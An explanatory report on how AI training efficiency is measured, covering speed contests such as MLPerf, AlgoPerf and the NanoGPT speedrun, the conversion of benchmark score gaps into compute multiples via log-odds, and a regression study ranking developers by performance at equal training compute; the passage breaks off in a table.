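Three public contests compare how long training takes to reach a fixed target. They differ in what entrants may change and in whether they count the effort of tuning. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step.

| Contest | Fixed | Free | Tuning |
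|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training | Model and target quality | Chips and software | Limited to listed settings; the search is not timed |
| AlgoPerf | Chips, models and targets | Training algorithm | Under published rules; timed in one of two tracks |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Chips, training text and target loss | Model, training algorithm and software | Unlimited and not timed |

#### MLPerf Training

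MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf Training mainly to compare computing systems. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* says the benchmark measures how fast systems train models "to a target quality metric". The table above describes the main division, in which everyone trains the same models.

MLCommons (2026) released the results of version 6.0, which added two benchmarks, in June. NVIDIA lists the following times among its wins. The last column is the number of chips multiplied by the time.

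| Model | Chips | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 8,192 | 7.07 | 965 |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion | 512 | 7.43 | 63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1,024 | 4.46 | 76 |

These runs cover only a short stretch of training, so the first row is not the time needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from scratch. EngGPT2, a much less expensive model, took about 250,000 chip-hours in total.

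Entrants can also get a better time by using more chips. Training times for the larger Llama model and GPT-OSS were within half a minute of each other, but the Llama run used 15 times as many chip-hours. In the previous version, 5.1, NVIDIA reported training the larger Llama model 2.7 times as fast as before, but it used twice as many chips, so chip-hours fell by a factor of only 1.35. Per-chip comparisons require knowing exactly which chips each run used. NVIDIA's table of wins lists GB300 systems for the DeepSeek-V3 run, while NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists GB200 systems. At equal scale, the GB300 is up to 1.6 times as fast.

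#### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf compares optimisers, the algorithms that turn a model's prediction error into changes to its parameters. Researchers publish many new optimisers, often after tuning them more carefully than the baselines they compare them with. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) hoped that stricter rules would end what they called a "cycle of hype and abandonment".

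The current version has nine workloads, each a fixed model and dataset with a target and a time limit, and all run on four A100 chips. For example, one image model must reduce its error rate to 22.6%, and a language model must reach a perplexity of 22.3. In the external-tuning track, entrants specify a range of hyperparameters, and the organisers try several settings on each workload and count the best trial. In the self-tuning track, an entry must handle all nine workloads without these trials, and any time it spends searching for settings counts towards its total. Entrants can adapt only the batch size, the number of examples per step, to each workload. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the first competition also used held-out variants of the workloads, which made it harder to tailor an optimiser to the tests.

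An entry's score depends on its time relative to the fastest entry on each workload. The organisers calculate the share of workloads on which the entry finished within 1.5 times the fastest time, within twice the fastest time, and so on for every factor up to a limit. They average these shares, so an entry that was fastest everywhere scores 1. An entry that misses a target gets no credit for that workload, however close it came.

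Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track of the first competition. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports that an updated version won again among 13 entries, though it reached only six of the nine targets. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a long-term memory of past updates to the standard AdamW optimiser. Its entrants had set that memory to switch on gradually over 500,000 steps, but the workloads last between 8,000 and 113,000 steps, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An AdEMAMix entry that did use the memory came twelfth.

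Software also affected the ranking. The top three entries all used the framework PyTorch, and a version of the winner in a rival framework, JAX, reached the targets on a different set of workloads. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes more progress per step than AdamW but needs extra matrix multiplications at each step. The JAX entry for Muon repeated those multiplications on every chip and scored 0.28. The PyTorch entry divided them among the chips and scored 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one difference at a time and found that better hyperparameters accounted for most of the gap. With those hyperparameters in place, dividing the work added 0.04 to the score.

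They also tested 100 settings each for Muon and NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. They measured speed as the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, which they estimated for some runs that had not reached it. With the best setting for each workload, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. With one setting for all nine workloads, NAdamW averaged 0.99 and Muon 0.93. Which optimiser is faster therefore depends on whether the user can tune the settings for each workload.

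#### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun gives entrants the most freedom. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's code repository, allows entrants to change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using eight H100s. The target comes from researcher Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. A second track has a target of 2.92, based on a larger GPT-2 model.

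The recorded time excludes the roughly seven minutes that software takes, before the first run, to translate the code into efficient instructions for the chips. After record 21, the organisers banned a slow tuning step in this preparation and began timing ten steps that had not been timed before. The same entry's time rose from 176 to about 180 seconds, a larger change than the reduction made by many later records.

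The compute used for tuning does not count either. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect let two AI coding agents work on a variant of the contest in which entrants improve the optimiser to reach the target in fewer steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours. The score includes the 2% reduction in steps but not the number of experiments needed to achieve it, which is H in the *Green AI* cost formula.

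METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, classified the 77 records set by March 2026, when the record stood at 1.43 minutes. Fairly simple changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about 21-fold of the total 31-fold speedup. The contest also produced Muon, an optimiser that developers have since used to train much larger models, although an optimiser's advantage can change with model size.

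On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reported that the record had fallen from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Each machine in the contest has CPUs as well as eight H100s, and earlier entries had left the CPUs mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

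This is a sixfold improvement by the contest's measure, but it took more text than a record from October 2025, which needed only 0.73 billion training tokens. The model also relies on the table whenever it makes a prediction, so part of the work moves from training to use, which the contest doesn't time.

### Early leads and the choice of target

Some training choices speed up early progress but worsen the final result. The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. Developers usually start with a high rate, which lets the model change quickly, and lower it towards the end, which lets the parameters settle and brings a rapid improvement. Lowering it early brings that improvement sooner, but the model then learns little more. Dehghani and colleagues show this for ResNet-101x3, a large image model that improved sooner with a short schedule but reached a clearly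 higher final accuracy with a long one. Similarly, a low value for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, gave faster progress at first but a worse model in the end.

A score taken halfway through a long run is therefore a poor estimate of what the method could do with half the time. A fair score curve needs a separate run for each budget, with a learning-rate schedule that ends at that budget. Schedule-Free AdamW avoids part of the problem by averaging the parameters during training instead of lowering the learning rate, so users don't have to choose the length of the run in advance.

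For the same reason, Dehghani and colleagues reject claims that a new method does almost as well as an old one with much less training. Suppose the old method reaches 80% after 100 hours and the new one reaches 79% after 30. The old method's developers may have tuned it only for its final score, and it might reach 79% or more with a 30-hour schedule. Dehghani and colleagues cite the example of an Atari-playing system that other researchers retuned after it had served as a baseline.

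A heavily tuned baseline can cause the opposite error. djdumpling and two classmates tried several newer optimisers in the speedrun, including AdEMAMix, and none of them helped. These optimisers build up long-term averages and need more steps to take effect than the roughly 1,500 in a run. They were also up against components that other contestants had tuned by hand for months. Such a failure is weak evidence about longer runs. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which Muon did best in short runs but two other optimisers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it in longer ones.

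The target can matter as much as the length of the run. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that reaches a given quality twice as fast as another may take longer to reach a slightly higher quality, or may never reach it. In AlgoPerf, for example, Muon's PyTorch entry narrowly missed several targets and came sixth, but rose to first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier. They note that the same percentage change eases some tasks more than others. With targets 10% easier, a baseline optimiser needed only 5% of its original time on ad-click prediction, but 75% on language modelling.

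In a close contest, much smaller changes in the target matter. Shortening the May 2026 speedrun code by 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds on djdumpling's development machine but raised the loss from 3.2794 to 3.2832, which is above the target. At that rate, allowing an extra 0.001 of loss would save about 0.4 seconds, most of the 0.6 seconds by which the new record won. Entrants must normally submit enough runs to show statistically that their average loss meets the target, but the organisers waive this test for changes that affect only the software. Later testing showed that at least two of records 22 to 25, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281. Jordan and colleagues let them stand because the likely cause was a change Jordan had made to the shared code.

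## Expressing score differences as multiples of compute

Speed contests work because every entrant trains to the same target. Published benchmark scores are rarely equal, so an analyst comparing two of them has to estimate how much extra training compute would have closed the gap.

### Why points are poor units

A point can represent very different amounts of progress, even within one benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did little better than random guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold increase could therefore add nothing or about 12 points, depending on where a developer started. Near 100%, each further point must again take more compute, because no score can go higher.

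Gains on different benchmarks are even harder to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) ask how a 10% gain in accuracy on a mathematics test compares with the same gain on a knowledge test, or with a 10% reduction in perplexity. They propose training compute as the common unit because more compute improves performance on most tasks.

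Qwen 3 led Olmo 3 by 9.8 points on GPQA. On the GPQA trend of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that lead corresponds to 10^(9.8/12), or about 6.6 times the compute. The two models are the same size and Qwen 3 learned from about six times as much text, so its pretraining took about six times as much compute. By this rough estimate, the extra compute explains nearly the whole gap. The close match may be partly luck, because the trend comes from models of 2023 and 2024, before developers trained models to reason at length.

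### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A new method A′ has a compute-equivalent gain of f(C) over an old method A if A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C. For example, if A needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and A′ needs 2 × 10²³, the gain is 5. This is a fixed-target comparison expressed as a ratio of compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function of compute, C, because it can change with scale. When it does, two reasonable calculations give different answers. Suppose the new method with 10 units of compute matches the old one with 100, and with 100 units matches the old one with 10,000. A team with an old model trained on 100 units could say the new method cuts its compute tenfold, because 10 units now give the same score. It could also say the new method is worth 100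 times the compute, because 100 units now give a score that used to take 10,000. Davidson and colleagues calculate the extra compute the old method would need, but they consider the saving at equal performance an equally valid definition.

The gain is undefined if the old method levels off below the new method's score. Multiplying the gains from separate improvements is also unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from the changes that separate an LSTM, an older type of language network, from a modern Transformer. The individual gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9.

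Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain of the methods used. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods five times as efficient as those of a reference year has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An early use of the term is in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which considered an efficiency gain of about 25-fold alongside 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs. Together these imply a 7.5-million-fold increase, although according to the paper the 25-fold figure is probably not representative of AI as a whole. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that better pretraining methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in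 the physical compute of notable models. Multiplying the two annual rates gives growth in effective compute of nearly twelvefold a year.

Nobody can measure effective compute directly, so analysts usually credit better methods with any improvement that physical compute does not explain. Any error in the assumed relationship between compute and capability therefore ends up in the efficiency estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity growth. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

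Definitions of effective compute also vary. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, include cheaper hardware because they want to know what a developer with a constant budget can train. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists several things that a single number leaves out, including that some calculations must run in sequence however many chips a developer has, and that new methods may reduce the cost of existing capabilities faster than they create new ones. *GATE* still uses effective compute and notes that major AI companies use it in planning. For example, an earlier Anthropic safety policy called for a comprehensive new assessment after six months or a more than fourfold increase in effective compute, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

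### What improvements after training are worth

Davidson and colleagues applied the compute-equivalent gain to techniques that improve a model after its initial training. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many above 20. The table lists some of them.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
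| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Using a second model to choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

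"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses scores from other papers rather than new experiments. In most cases, it compares a small model that has the improvement with a larger model that lacks it and scores lower. For chain-of-thought prompting, the comparison uses Google's PaLM models. On two sets of mathematics problems, the prompts raised the 62-billion-parameter model's scores by more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The prompts were therefore equivalent to at least a ninefold increase in training compute.

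Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure tends to produce high estimates. When several pairs of models were available for a benchmark, they normally kept the pair with the highest gain. The original papers may also have chosen benchmarks that favored their techniques. Two of the 13 estimates compare models from different families, so some of the difference may come from architecture or training data. A gain can also be high only because extra training compute barely raises scores on a benchmark, so that even a modest improvement equals a large multiple of compute.

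The chain-of-thought estimate is also too high because Google trained the largest PaLM model on too little text for its size. The model scored lower than one with the same compute and a better balance of size and data would have, so an improvement that matches it looks more valuable than it is. Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with other models that were probably better balanced, and found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless. They attribute the lower figures partly to the balance of model size and data, and partly to the benchmarks, most of which involve less mathematics.

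Where Davidson and colleagues had enough scores, they also fitted a straight line to score against the logarithm of compute. By this estimate, fine-tuning on scientific papers improved the score on the MATH benchmark as much as multiplying compute by 1,700 would. Adding majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer, raised the multiple to 1.2 million. The researchers consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that a straight line is the wrong shape.

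### Why accuracy is S-shaped in log compute

Fogelson and colleagues extend an earlier argument by Schaeffer and others to explain the shape. It begins with the scaling law for loss, without the floor E:

L = k · C^(−a)

Since loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct token's probability, a typical probability of producing a correct token is:

p = e^(−L)

If an answer takes T tokens, all of them must be right, and mistakes are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p multiplied by itself T times:

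accuracy = p^T = e^(−T·L) = e^(−T·k·C^(−a))

The table applies this to a 100-token answer. It sets *a* to 0.154, the value from a study by Hoffmann and colleagues, and assumes a loss of 0.05 per token at the lowest compute level.

| Compute | Correct tokens | Correct answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 0.7% | |
| 10² | 97.6% | 8.5% | 7.9 |
| 10⁴ | 98.8% | 29.8% | 21.3 |
| 10⁶ | 99.4% | 55.1% | 25.3 |
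| 10⁸ | 99.7% | 74.6% | 19.5 |
| 10¹⁰ | 99.9% | 86.6% | 12.0 |
| 10¹² | 99.9% | 93.1% | 6.6 |

Each row has 100 times the compute of the one before, but the gain in correct answers is small at first, largest in the middle and small again at the end. Token accuracy improves without any jump, but whole answers improve quickly in the middle because a small reduction in the error rate per token, repeated over 100 tokens, makes many more answers correct.

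Near the top of the curve, the share of wrong answers is approximately T·L. Halving it means halving the loss, which takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute, or about 90 times with a = 0.154. This multiple is very sensitive to a. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in small Transformers, with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens, which would raise the multiple to about 1,700. Keeping the same accuracy on an answer twice as long also takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute.

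The argument is an idealisation, because many answers can be correctly worded in more than one way and one mistake in a calculation makes later ones more likely. But Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that the same formula fits real benchmark scores well. They trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula to the smaller runs with the same ratio of tokens to parameters. It predicted scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger with an average error of about two points over 12 benchmarks. The largest error, 5.6 points, was on a set of mathematics word problems.

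Those models shared a training recipe, which makes prediction easier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that such predictions failed under realistic conditions in several recent papers. The S-shape also appears in reinforcement learning, where *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes progress that is slow at first, then rapid, and then saturates. But over a limited range, an S-curve is hard to tell from a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to its reinforcement learning runs, and both matched the observed scores. The two fits would give very different estimates if extended to much higher scores.

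### Converting scores with log-odds

Analysts can straighten an S-curve by converting scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% has 2.20 and a score of 95% has 2.94. If log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a difference between two scores converts as follows:

multiple of compute = 10^(difference in log-odds / slope)

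The slope is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates it at 0.79 for MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds. Dividing that by 0.79 gives 0.51, so the rise corresponds to 10^0.51, or about 3.3, times the compute. A rise from 90% to 95% is half as many points but adds 0.75, which corresponds to about 8.8 times the compute.

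The slope has a standard error of 0.19 and may not be constant. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 for major developers' models trained with less compute and 0.47 for those trained with more. The last three columns of the table below give the multiple of compute at each slope.

| Rise in score | Slope 1.10 | Slope 0.79 | Slope 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 90% to 95% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 40 |
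| 94% to 96% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 8.2 |

The formula behind the S-curve also implies that the slope falls as the score rises. With a = 0.154, the slope would be about 0.9 at a score of 10%, 0.5 at 50% and less than 0.4 at 90%. Other differences between large and small models could explain the regression results, but a constant slope of 0.79 may well understate the compute needed for gains at high scores. At that slope, halving a small error rate takes 7.5 times the compute, compared with 90 times in the derivation.

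Even with the right slope, the conversion magnifies noise at high scores. On a test with 500 questions, scores of 94% and 96% differ by ten correct answers, which the conversion turns into 3.5 times the compute. If the results are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for that multiple runs from about 0.6 to 19, so the lower-scoring model might be the better one. Near the middle of the scale, a two-point difference, from 50% to 52%, converts to only 1.3 times the compute. Many benchmarks are smaller and noisier. For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI lists standard deviations of mostly two to four points for individual models.

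The formula also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%. Guessing sets a higher floor on multiple-choice tests, and *Universal scaling law* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the floor from the success rate before taking the logarithm:

log-odds = ln((score − floor) / (1 − score))

On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. When scores are corrected for guessing, a rise from 50% to 60% corresponds to 5.1 times the compute at a slope of 0.79, instead of 3.3 times without the correction. Mertens and colleagues estimated their slope for corrected scores, so an analyst should make the same correction before using it.

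Krajewski and colleagues point out that mislabelled and ambiguous questions can keep the ceiling below 100%. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore fits curves with an adjustable ceiling as well as a floor. At high scores, the choice of ceiling can affect the result more than anything else. If 3% of a test's questions have a wrong answer key and the true ceiling is 97%, a rise from 94% to 96% is equivalent to using 26 times the compute, compared with 3.5 times if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%.

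### Reading a chart with a logarithmic cost axis

Developers often plot score against compute on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how to read such charts in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). On the more familiar charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, such as those showing the number of transistors on a chip over time, a straight line means exponential growth and makes the rise look slower than it is. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic and shows cost, a straight line means that each equal gain in score multiplies the cost by the same factor, so steady progress requires exponentially rising spending.

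On GPQA Diamond, for example, a gain of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute appears as a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Moving from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP adds 12 points and takes another 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The next 12 points take another 9 × 10²⁵, ten times as many, although the two steps look the same size on the chart.

OpenAI published charts like this in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model, with accuracy rising steadily as the model used more inference compute. Ord compared them with results from researchers who ran ordinary models up to thousands of times per problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. This brute-force approach also produced a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was more efficient than brute force, but he could not tell from the shape of the line, and OpenAI had left the numbers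 off the compute axis.

A logarithmic axis can also hide how far apart two systems' budgets are. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored up to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, compared with 32% for o1. But even the cheaper version of o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1. The more expensive version used over 1,000 times as much and cost about $3,000 per task, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. The chart never showed the two models at the same cost, so readers could not compare them at a fixed budget. OpenAI had also fine-tuned o3 for this benchmark.

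When two curves cover the same scores, the horizontal distance between them gives the ratio of the resources the two methods need. If the axis shows training compute, that ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. A better method may only move the curve to the left, which reduces the resources needed by the same factor at every score. Ord is more impressed by a higher plateau or a steeper slope. His example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip moves that cannot affect its decision. The compute needed still grows exponentially, but pruning halves the exponent, so the line on the chart becomes twice as steep.

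A steeper line is weaker evidence when the systems have different scores, because any S-curve is steepest near its middle. Plotting log-odds on the vertical axis removes much of this effect. Ord asks developers to test old and new models over overlapping budgets, and ideally to add curves for brute force and for people.

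## How models and developers rank at equal training compute

The log-odds conversion expresses the gap between two scores as a multiple of compute. With enough models, a regression can do the same for developers and estimate which get more performance from each operation. Mertens and colleagues fitted one to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to separate the effects of larger training runs, methods shared across the field, and each developer's own techniques, which they call "secret sauce".

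### The data and the regression

Most of the scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested freely downloadable models under the same conditions until March 2025. The researchers added 87 models from the leaderboard run by the creators of MMLU-Pro, which includes some scores reported by the models' developers. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and collected most of the token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers. For 16 proprietary models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, they used a third party's estimates of model size and training data. They left out ten reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering.

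The regression has this form:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The period effect captures progress that all developers shared. The developer effect measures how far a company's models score above or below those of small developers with the same compute and release period. The model effect is whatever remains. The log-odds conversion turns each effect into a compute factor. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.41, so its factor is 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 60. A small developer would typically need about 60 times as much compute as Microsoft to reach the same score.

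Shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first period (which ended in September 2023) and the last (which began in July 2024). According to the regression's coefficients, the factor was already 7.8 in the middle period, so all of the gain had come by then.

Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to divide the credit for differences in score among the explanatory factors. The method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. For example, if compute alone explains 40% of the variation, developer alone explains 20%, and both together explain 50%, then compute adds 40 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second. Its share is the average, 35 points, and the developer's share is 15.

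Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45% and 36% remained unexplained. Developer effects accounted for 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and shared progress for 3% to 10%.

### The order before and after adjustment

The study gives scores and compute for five models at the ends of its trends. The last column below, calculated from the regression's coefficients, shows how many times more compute a small developer's typical model from the first period would have needed for the same score. The scores are corrected for guessing.

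| Model | MMLU-Pro score | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 84.6% | 10^27.6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.2% | 10^25.8 | 160 |
| Llama 2 70B (Meta) | 30.2% | 10^23.9 | 60 |
| Minitron 4B (Nvidia) | 18.0% | 10^21.4 | 2,600 |
| Flan-UL2 (Google) | 16.6% | 10^23.1 | 40 |

At equal training compute, GPT-4.5 falls from first place to last, and Minitron rises from fourth to first. GPT-4.5 is also inefficient for an OpenAI model. Its model effect corresponds to a factor of about 0.25, so OpenAI's typical model would have reached the same score with about a quarter of the compute.

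Such gaps within one company are common. At the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th percentile, even after the regression allows for developer and release period. At the study's slope, that is the difference between scoring 30% and scoring about 60%. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible causes. The model effect also includes errors in the compute figures, so some of the spread may not reflect differences in efficiency.

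The next table ranks the ten major developers. The middle column uses the full sample. The last column uses only these developers' 61 models with above-median compute, for which the slope is 0.47.

| Developer | All models (small developers = 1) | Larger models (Microsoft = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 0.000005 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 1 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 0.4 |
| xAI | 13 | 5.5 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 3.3 |
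| Anthropic | 9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 0.1 |
| Google | 6 | 0.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Microsoft is about ten times as efficient as Google in the full sample but only 1.2 times as efficient among larger models, where xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic overtake it. These three had no models in the smaller half of the sample, so their positions in the full sample depend on whether a line fitted mostly to small models keeps the same slope at 100 or 1,000 times the compute. Their standard errors are large as a result, and the 95% confidence interval for OpenAI's factor of 10 runs from roughly 0.2 to 550.

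Nvidia ranks first in the full sample, but the regression on larger models puts it about 200,000 times behind Microsoft. No plausible difference in skill is that large, so one or two unusual models probably caused the gap. There is good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but a ranking based on so few models isn't very reliable.

### What the 6·N·D estimate hides

The efficiency factors of two of the five models in the first table depend heavily on the compute figure used. One is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active for any token. The study's figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches a calculation with all 671 billion parameters. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 18 times less. With that figure and the same regression line, DeepSeek-V3's efficiency factor rises from 160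 to about 3,000. DeepSeek's last place among the major developers may therefore be due in good part to how the study counted compute for its mixture-of-experts models.

Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left on about 94 billion tokens, with the larger model as teacher. The study's figure of 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the retraining. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens had already taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 300 times as much. Including that compute lowers Minitron's factor from 2,600 to about 9.

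This also affects one of the study's main results, a reported 50-fold fall in the compute major developers needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues measured the fall from Flan-UL2 to Minitron, but Minitron took more compute than Flan-UL2 if its parent model is included. The 50-fold fall therefore applies only to companies that already own a larger model. Mertens and colleagues also found a nearly 8,000-fold fall with small developers included, but they did not name the models behind it.

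The sample of 809 is also less varied than it looks. The researchers identified token counts for 211 base models, which account for 770 leaderboard entries, so most entries are variants of a model already in the data. A fine-tuned version with no published token count gets the count of its base model. Where both pretraining and fine-tuning counts were available, including the fine-tuning tokens made little difference to the results. But two variants with almost the same compute can have very different scores, and the regression treats the whole difference as efficiency.

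Random errors in compute also flatten the fitted slope, and dividing by a flatter slope inflates every compute factor. If Microsoft's effect stayed at 1.41 but the true slope were 1.10, the value for major developers' smaller models, Microsoft's factor would be 19 instead of 60.

### Teachers, synthetic data and targeting

Microsoft's entries include the Phi family, small models trained heavily on textbook-style synthetic text, much of it generated by stronger OpenAI models. Mertens and colleagues count teacher models and high-quality datasets as part of a developer's secret sauce, so a high factor for Microsoft is consistent with their definition. That factor does not imply that Microsoft could have built the stronger models with a sixtieth of the usual compute.

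Phi-4 allows a rough estimate of how much the teacher model could matter. It has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data added about a quarter to that. If the same were true of all Microsoft's models, including this compute would lower the factor from 60 to 48. OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4o, which wrote the data. If it was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to common estimates for GPT-4, counting all of it toward Phi-4 would raise the total 25-fold and lower the factor to 2.4.

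A fair measure of Microsoft's skill would count part of the teacher model's compute toward Phi-4, because Microsoft could not have made the same data without a teacher, but one teacher serves many students. Other developers use synthetic data too, so a consistent count would also lower their factors. Still, the teacher's compute could account for most of Microsoft's advantage, and the regression cannot separate it from better filtering or training.

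A developer can also raise its factor by training on material that resembles the benchmark. The effect is largest for weak models. At the study's slope, a rise in score from 30% to 35% looks like a doubling of efficiency, and a rise from 10% to 15% like a fourfold gain. Microsoft's whole factor is equivalent to a rise from 30% to 64%, so such training would have to be very effective to explain all of it.

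Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on 785 models with MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

| Result | MMLU-Pro | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from shared progress | 7.5-fold | 11-fold |
| Efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles | 41-fold | 186-fold |
| Compute's share of the top model's performance, first period | 77% | 75% |
| Compute's share, last period | 88% | 73% |

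They suspect that some developers targeted mathematics. A developer may legitimately train a model on mathematical text to make it good at mathematics. But the compute factor then describes performance on one subject, and a buyer with other uses may not get the same advantage. The replication also uses largely the same models and compute figures. It tests whether the results depend on the choice of benchmark, but it would reproduce any mistake about active parameters or teacher models.

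### How much of the frontier is compute

The study's most quoted result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues got this figure by dividing the predicted log-odds of two models into parts. Compute contributed 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. In the Shapley decomposition, which is a separate analysis, compute explains less than half of the variation.

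Such shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero. The published percentages fit a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²² FLOP would give about 52% and 81% instead.

The change between the two models avoids this problem. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, log-odds rose by 2.5 while compute grew about 5,000-fold.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
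|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
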